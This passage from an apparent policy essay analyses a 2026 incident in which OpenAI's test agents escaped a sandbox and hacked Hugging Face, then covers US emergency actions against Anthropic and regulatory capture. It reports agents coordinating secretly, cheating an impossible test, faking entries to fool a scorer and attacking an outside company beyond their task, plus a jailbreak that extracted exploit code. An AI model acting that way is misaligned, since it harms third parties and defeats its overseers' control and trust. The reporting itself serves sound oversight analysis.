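Many security specialists blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, of the advisory firm IANS Research, said the same event could be described as an escaped model or a badly built sandbox. He strongly suspected that OpenAI's testing laboratory was at fault and, if so, saw no reason for any business to trust the company with sensitive data again.

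| Account | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Remarkable capability (Delangue) | Nobody in particular | Wider access to capable AI for defenders |
| Danger from superintelligence (Miotti) | Companies racing to build it | An international ban |
| Containment failure (Guido, Williams) | OpenAI | Better sandboxes, outside audits and liability |

The remedies in the last row are mostly Klonick's, since Guido and Williams were diagnosing the failure rather than proposing laws. The Decoder reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This proposal fits either of the last two accounts.

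People who wanted technical fixes also disagreed about what to work on. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, which is widely read in the AI safety world, thought sandboxes were more promising than training models to behave well. The commenter argued that a model that behaved 99.9 per cent of the time would be much better than any existing one but would still misbehave a thousand times in a million runs, while a sandbox could in theory be provably secure. But a useful sandbox has to contain software, and OpenAI's models escaped through the software in the company's sandbox.

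### An apology or an advertisement?

Klonick mostly agreed with the security specialists, but she objected mainly to OpenAI's language. She argued that OpenAI could have described a company that lowered its safeguards and built a weak sandbox, but instead described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement", she wrote. OpenAI had also enrolled Hugging Face in its trusted-access programme, which made the victim a user of the technology that had attacked it. Klonick thought the announcement could also help OpenAI go public, and she called it criti-hype. She did not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach.

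Klonick worried that legislators would write the wrong law. A law mandating a kill switch, which lets someone shut a model down, would address the danger of a machine that is too powerful. It would not require a company to report an accident, let outsiders inspect its tests or compensate the people it harms. Most existing and proposed AI rules also did not cover models used only inside companies, where this breach began. And a poor law is hard to get rid of once everyone has adapted to it. Her example was website cookie notices, which persist although people know they do relatively little good.

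OpenAI's announcement supports her up to a point. It used the words "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art", which are odd for a company to use about its own accident. It also included a British government chart of models' hacking ability, and the blog post *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* observed that OpenAI's software ranked first. But in the same announcement OpenAI disclosed the reduced safeguards and promised to strengthen containment, monitoring and access controls. This gave readers grounds to blame the company, as Klonick did.

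Safety researchers had warned for years that a capable model might break out of a test and attack someone outside, so they could reply that they had predicted this. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the hack was "just a matter of time". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that it was the first very big example of such a model harming a third party. Klonick granted that the safety community could plausibly claim vindication, but answered that people can accept that the event happened without accepting OpenAI's description of it.

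Mowshowitz dismissed the marketing theory more rudely. Klonick quotes him as writing that "the Hugging Face attack was not a marketing pitch you morons". The insult may not have been his own, because the blogger Marcel Weiß found very similar words in a post that Mowshowitz's article quotes from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles argued that no company advertises a product by saying that it sometimes goes out of control and commits crimes. Another post in the article noted that the theory would require either that Hugging Face had lied to the police or that OpenAI had thought it good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint.

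These arguments refute the idea of a stunt, which Klonick had not proposed. Casey Newton came closer to her claim in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He considered whether OpenAI might benefit from presenting a serious failure as proof of ability, but doubted that any benefit could outweigh the harm of seeming unable to control its models. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He is probably right about the balance, but a company harmed by an accident still has a reason to describe it in the least damaging way, and Klonick's argument depends only on that.

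### What the models were doing

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, provided much better evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found one another through an internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The trouble usually began when agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

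The agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the break-in gained them nothing. They could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

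Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in anyway. A few refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Agents had faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

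These findings support Miotti in part, because the models did something harmful that no human had asked for, and recognising that it was wrong did not stop most of them. But they were trying to pass a test, and METR did not describe any larger ambition. To justify a ban on superintelligence from these findings, one also has to argue that more capable models would behave the same way when more is at stake, and that companies could not learn to prevent it. Delangue's admiration also has some basis, since METR thought the agents achieved things together that a single one probably could not have. But they also got in each other's way and spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

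METR could say much less about the company. OpenAI chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information, and the agreed terms excluded assessing the quality of its safeguards and response. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them.

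### What OpenAI had missed

The strongest evidence against OpenAI came from OpenAI. It published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer OpenAI technical report on the same day as METR's findings. Together they give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and the agents' message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
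- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, until Hugging Face shut them out.
- **19 July:** Agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. An alert finally prompted the company to begin stopping the tests.
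- **20 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same attack.

In July OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had been rid of the intruders for six days. The announcement did not mention the warnings of May and June, which OpenAI may not yet have connected, since it had learned of its own involvement only the day before. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash in early July did not understand what the message board meant.

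Ordinary precautions would probably have helped a great deal. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because by August the company knew what to look for. OpenAI also gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that this could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

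Guido and Williams had therefore guessed well. Klonick went further, writing that the models got out "because someone left the door open", which is not quite what happened. The sandbox gave the models no direct internet access, and they had to find unknown flaws to get past it. But OpenAI's staff had already caught models doing this, repaired the flaws they knew about, and restarted the test without the monitors. Explaining the breach requires both the models' ability and the company's carelessness. The August reports support what Newton wrote in July, that companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them.

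OpenAI's tone had changed by then. It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred", and it had paused part of the training of its next models, an expensive step if it only wanted publicity. Still, it called the breach a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", which presented the lesson as one for everyone, although OpenAI was the company that had ignored its alerts. In the technical report it also urged other organisations to use more AI in their defences. That may be good advice, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in giving it because it sells AI.

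### Rogue, escaped or accidental

Journalists used stronger words than OpenAI did. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a story for the German broadcaster DW, reported that "OpenAI on Tuesday said that its advanced artificial intelligence models went rogue". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the company as saying that the models "escaped their sandbox". OpenAI's written announcement uses neither "rogue" nor "escaped". This weakens Klonick's case a little, because the company was not the only source of the dramatic language.

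The programmer Simon Willison (2026) treated the breach as an accident from the start in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. On 22 July, one Fortune article called it a "rogue" hacking incident and a "warning shot", a phrase OpenAI adopted five weeks later, while a Fortune newsletter said OpenAI's models had "accidentally" compromised Hugging Face. NYU's *What Went Wrong* used the phrase "went rogue" about a model in its title, but Justin Cappos, the professor it quoted, blamed the way companies train models and the competition that discourages any of them from adding safety controls alone.

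Calling an AI "rogue" casts it as the enemy that threat-based framing needs, which made the word convenient in Washington. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue," said Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as he and a Republican colleague presented a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. BOOM's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that congressional staff had finished drafting the bill by 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly, so the breach cannot have inspired it. But the breach gave the sponsors an example, and calling the models "rogue" made that example fit their argument. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told Fortune that the people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit".

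### Meta's turn

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had also hacked into another company's systems and changed them during a security test. The news came out in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* for The Information. Anthropic had disclosed the week before that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, which it discovered after OpenAI's admission led it to check its records.

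Meta blamed Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for it, for accidentally giving the model internet access. An Irregular spokesperson denied that the incident involved a "sandbox escape" and called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model attacked a real company once it was online, but this was more plainly a failed test than OpenAI's case because the model did not have to break out of anything.

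The public reaction to Meta's disclosure was much weaker than the reaction to OpenAI's admission. Huo (2026), reporting for American public radio in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Willison (2026) introduced the news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Within two days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress were citing the danger of rogue AI to promote their bill, and an outside investigation and long reports from both companies followed. Meta's disclosure drew no comparable response in the following days, though the comparison is rough because nobody has published a count of the coverage.

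The contrast between a runaway machine and a contractor's mistake is only one possible reason Meta's admission drew less attention. Meta was the third company in little more than two weeks to make such an admission, so the story would have lost some novelty however anyone described it. The victim's identity probably mattered too. Hugging Face is well known, spoke first and published a 23-page account of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Meta did not name the company its model had hacked, so there was no publicly known victim to contradict its version or add to it.

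One official, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), did respond quickly. On 7 August she wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the model had "conducted an autonomous attack" on "a real-world target". Her concerns were closer to Guido's, though someone arguing for a kill switch might have used the same words. She asked whether Meta's safeguards and sandbox were adequate, whether the company could detect such behaviour as it happened, and how it decided to test a model with reduced protections.

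## What emergency powers have governments used on AI companies?

The US government's most drastic step against an AI company came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, although nobody had reported any damage from them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the main public responses were a bill in Congress and, months later, a lawsuit by a state. One possible reason for the difference is that the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

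### The Pentagon's label

The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company prohibited customers from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

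On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon argued that a company so insistent on restrictions might one day sabotage its own software.

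Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. She found evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the San Francisco court ruled against the Pentagon again in August. The court noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and were discussing sensitive uses of its new model, Mythos, which it did not think they would do if they truly feared sabotage.

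The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

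The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but they disagreed about how far judges should trust the Pentagon's account of a danger. A buyer can reasonably refuse a product with conditions, and the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse. The label went further because it also limited what contractors could buy and classified a disagreement over terms as a threat to the nation.

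### Early access for the government

On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order on AI and computer security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). He directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which AI developers could show the government their most capable models early.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are capable enough to fall under the executive order. A developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

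Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He had little choice because, as Just Security explained, a president needs a law from Congress to create such a requirement, and the order did not cite one.

The classified threshold is harder to defend than the early access. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing the tests would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA finds dangerous, and might help developers prepare for the tests rather than make their models safer. But a company can't plan around a standard it can't see. RUSI contrasts the order with European law, where officials can also demand access to a model, but only under powers set out in a published statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could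 miss important models if developers declined to take part.

The order bypassed no rule if companies really could decline, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department gave them reason to doubt that they could.

### How one letter switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

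Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explain the law that Lutnick used. It led to the shutdown in five steps:

1. The Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before they send certain technology abroad. It normally does this by publishing a rule.
2. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes the licence requirement on that company immediately and confidentially, without a draft rule or public comments.
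3. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
4. Lutnick required a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents of the United States.
5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. To be sure of obeying, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

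The department had sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia as recently as the year before to control sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Those letters concerned particular products and buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other covers products that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country. He set no end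 date and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

### The jailbreak behind the letter

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found one for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain by inventing a problem.

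In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released the same evening, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only orally. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

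Anthropic then tested other models to support its case. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it asked to write the exploit could do so, even its own small model Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The tests show that the example that alarmed officials was weak, but they don't rule out that the jailbreak could have unlocked something worse. That fear was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expected that somebody eventually would. Anthropic was also testing in its own defence, but it reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's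 Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

### The case for acting fast

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models, but the government did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, a government ally and former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get a working "cyber weapon" out of Fable 5. According to Rozenshtein's summary of this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

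There are good reasons for a government to be able to act within hours. Anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is online, and an ordinary rule may take months. A confidential letter also avoids revealing the weakness to attackers. Officials who believed Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese hackers and Mythos had reason to worry about a hole in the safeguards. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal argument but accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had "a factual basis in public record".

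The rest of the government's case is less convincing. According to Dawn, officials first contacted Anthropic about the problem on 12 June, the day of the letter, so they gave up on persuasion in less than a day. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Withdrawing the model also did little to keep the demonstrated ability from attackers if eight other models had it. Officials then had eighteen days to give their reasons, though urgency can explain why they acted before giving them.

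### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the government had released the less restricted model first. That makes sense only if its main concern was who used the models rather than which tasks each model would perform.

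Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises.

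The filter solved the problem that prompted the letter. The promises will probably matter for longer, because they give officials influence over models that did not exist in June. The two sides negotiated the promises in private, so other companies cannot tell what they would have to do in the same position.

### Is using a model an export?

The strongest legal objection is that people who use Fable 5 do not receive it. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

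The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that a foreign company can obtain some of a model's technology without seeing the weights by training its own model on the first model's answers, a practice called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the deemed export rule still exempts that version. Second, the government could argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but Lutnick restricted whole models rather than particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein still finds the legal basis for the restriction more plausible than the one for the supply-chain label.

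On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the department asking it to explain the legal basis for the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order.

The letter resembles the encryption export rules of the 1990s, when the same department controlled software because foreign enemies might use it. But those rules applied to every exporter, and anyone could look up the permitted key lengths, whereas Lutnick's letter named one company and set no technical threshold. Americans could also use strong encryption at home, while the letter in practice cut off their access to Fable 5 too. The free speech argument from Daniel Bernstein's case has also returned. Legion LegalTech argued that the law protects Fable and its answers as informational materials. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating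 AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free speech protections. The department ended its order a week after Legion sued, much as officials had relaxed the encryption rules before the courts reached a final decision in Bernstein's case.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it not to. No law required OpenAI to wait for the government's approval. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the situation "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

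Lawyers and policy analysts call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies need permission in practice though not in law. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several measures together created the system. The government secretly sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. Other companies learned from the Anthropic letter what might happen if they refused. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but people on the right made the same argument. When Trump signed the June order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would lead to involuntary licensing, and in *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions as proof.

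Only Anthropic received an order. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and it had other reasons to please the government, including its military contract. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from an administration that has just shut down a rival's product. The phrase is still fair, though it makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered.

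The export letter is the clearest case of full securitization since the espionage report of November 2025. Officials claimed that foreign military intelligence might use the models against the United States. The enabling audience was tiny because Lutnick could impose the measure without the agreement of Congress or the public. The department had never used an "is informed" letter to restrict an AI model, and it had long told companies that remote access was not an export. Changing that position for a whole technology would normally call for a public rule, though a defender could say that Lutnick bypassed no rule because Congress allows such letters.

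### What followed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents caused harm in July, but the publicly known government responses went through ordinary channels. Ted Lieu used his warning about rogue AI to promote the AI Kill Switch Act, which he presented with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to Klonick's summary, the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

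The shutdown bill is a more ordinary measure than an export licence, though it sounds more drastic. Legislators can amend it, companies can argue against it, and anyone can read its thresholds. Klonick doubted that the government needed a new kill switch when it already had one in export law.

The Commerce Department has shown no public sign of sending OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's, although such letters are confidential. The first major legal action came from a state. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state adopted the security specialists' account of the breach. OpenAI can contest that account with evidence in court, whereas Anthropic had no such opportunity before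 it switched off its models.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The breach was at most one cause, because public alarm about AI had by then grown for several other reasons. Creating a task force does not in itself restrict any model, but the choice of leader suggests that Trump saw advanced AI as a matter for the intelligence agencies.

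### From safety to security

The institutions that test AI had moved in the same direction before any of these incidents. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. RUSI sees both changes as signs of securitization, and notes that the American body's new mandate centred on national security. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift in American policy, from making AI follow human values to protecting it from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

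A new name doesn't prove much about an institution's work, and the British institute's tests of Mythos Preview were careful and modest in their conclusions. But both governments changed the names before Anthropic's espionage report, so the later incidents cannot have caused the shift. By the time those incidents happened, officials already expected AI to be a security problem, which probably made a security response easier. Trump's June order let the NSA decide which models to cover and gave only a consulting role to the standards agency that houses the American centre. The Atlantic Council wants the centre to lead the evaluations because the centre works under public agreements with developers.

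### Harm, ability or an old quarrel?

The table compares the main measures, leaving out the task force because its announcement placed no duties on companies.

| Measure | Trigger | Claim | Legal basis | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label, March | Anthropic refused contract terms | Claude endangers military systems | Two procurement laws | One designation ruled unlawful, one upheld | Two federal courts |
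| Executive order, June | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Advanced AI creates new security risks | General presidential authority | No end date | No public review of the framework |
| Export letter, June | Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Foreign military intelligence could use the models | Export control law | 12 to 30 June | Private talks and a customer's lawsuit |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Drafted before news of the breach, then promoted with it | AI systems can go rogue | Would need a new law | Proposed | Congress |
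| California's lawsuit, November | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate | A state's power to sue | Began 16 November | Court |

The federal government responded much more strongly to a product's claimed ability than to actual harm. In June it took away a product because of what someone might do with it. Anthropic said it had deployed that product to hundreds of millions of people. In July there was a victim and a police report, but no publicly known federal restriction on the company responsible. But these are only two cases, and they differ in more than the amount of harm.

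Export law, despite the doubts about it, fitted the June case better than the Hugging Face breach. A licence requirement lets officials keep a product from foreign customers, but the breach happened during OpenAI's own tests, so there were no customers to cut off. OpenAI had also begun stopping the tests before it told the public, so an emergency order would have had less to prevent.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible explanation for the export letter. Hegseth welcomed the letter and defended throwing the company out of the Pentagon, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were "not that seriously spooked" by Fable 5 and were using the law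 to hurt a company they disliked.

That theory fits the supply-chain label, which grew directly out of the contract dispute and did not follow any hacking incident, better than it fits the letter. The warning came from Amazon, not the Pentagon, and officials had reportedly approved Fable 5 only days before. They also held back OpenAI's next model, and they ended the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. An administration that mainly wanted to punish the company could have dragged out the talks. The quarrel more likely made both sides quicker to distrust each other over a problem that officials took seriously.

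Whether a company complied may have mattered as much as the danger or the quarrel. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and it received no known order. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a similar request and received an order within hours. Anthropic says it saw only weak evidence and no reason to withdraw a product. The Commerce Department could help settle the matter by publishing what Amazon told it and what it asked Anthropic to do.

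## Does emergency treatment strengthen the largest AI companies?

The June order hurt Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, by taking Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days. Critics still expect security measures to help such companies in the long run, because the measures will burden smaller competitors more. The evidence partly supports this, since some large firms found many more flaws in their software after they got a model that others could not use. But nobody has shown that emergency treatment increased any company's share of the AI market, and the leading companies were far ahead before it began.

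### How a rule can help the firms it restrains

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often want regulation and get rules that mainly benefit them. This happens because a few firms gain a lot, while everyone else loses too little to fight back. Brito and Watkins gave a similar reason for growing cybersecurity budgets. Keeping newcomers out is one of the most valuable favours a government can do for an industry. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since it was created in 1938.

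*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a less direct method. A firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the firm comes out ahead if its price rises by more than its average cost. In a standard example from American coal mining in the 1950s, a small mining company alleged that the large, mechanised mines had agreed with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. Small mines needed more workers for each ton of coal, so high wages raised their costs most.

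Fixed compliance costs can have a similar effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that risk reports, audits and security staff cost every AI company $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of $500 million, but 0.1 per cent for a firm with sales of $20 billion. If the larger firm keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it can recover the cost by taking $40 million of business from the smaller one. The smaller firm would lose 8 per cent of its sales and still have to pay the $20 million.

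Real compliance costs usually grow somewhat with a firm's size, so the gap is narrower than the fortyfold difference in the example. After Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, about nine times the 13 cents that large ones paid.

### Lists, contacts and secrets

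Security measures can also favour large companies in ways that have little to do with compliance costs. Trusted-access programmes, for example, favour the organisations they admit. Anthropic chose mainly very large technology firms for the first Glasswing group because so many other organisations depend on their software. That was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it gave the firms with the most resources another advantage.

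Contacts in government can also favour large companies. When Amazon's researchers worried about Fable 5 in June, the company took its concerns to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) explains that Bessent already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. A start-up that found the same problem might have struggled to reach anyone so senior. RUSI notes that giving the government early access can be "a moat and a procurement advantage", since other customers may value a supplier that officials trust.

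Close ties also give officials power over the company. RUSI's article calls this opposite danger "capture", meaning that the government shapes what the companies sell. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and a company that officials have just called a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse their requests.

Secrecy adds requirements that established companies can meet more easily. For example, a developer that wants to discuss the NSA's classified tests in detail will probably need staff with security clearances. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a similar point about proposals for certifying models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

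Limits on open-weight models could most directly help companies that sell closed models. If a law requires developers to be able to shut a model down, the maker of an open-weight model cannot comply once people have downloaded copies. Customers who can no longer get a free model may pay for a closed one. But the case for restricting a dangerous model is also strongest when its weights are open, because nobody can recall the copies or repair their safeguards on other people's computers.

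### What Glasswing did for its members

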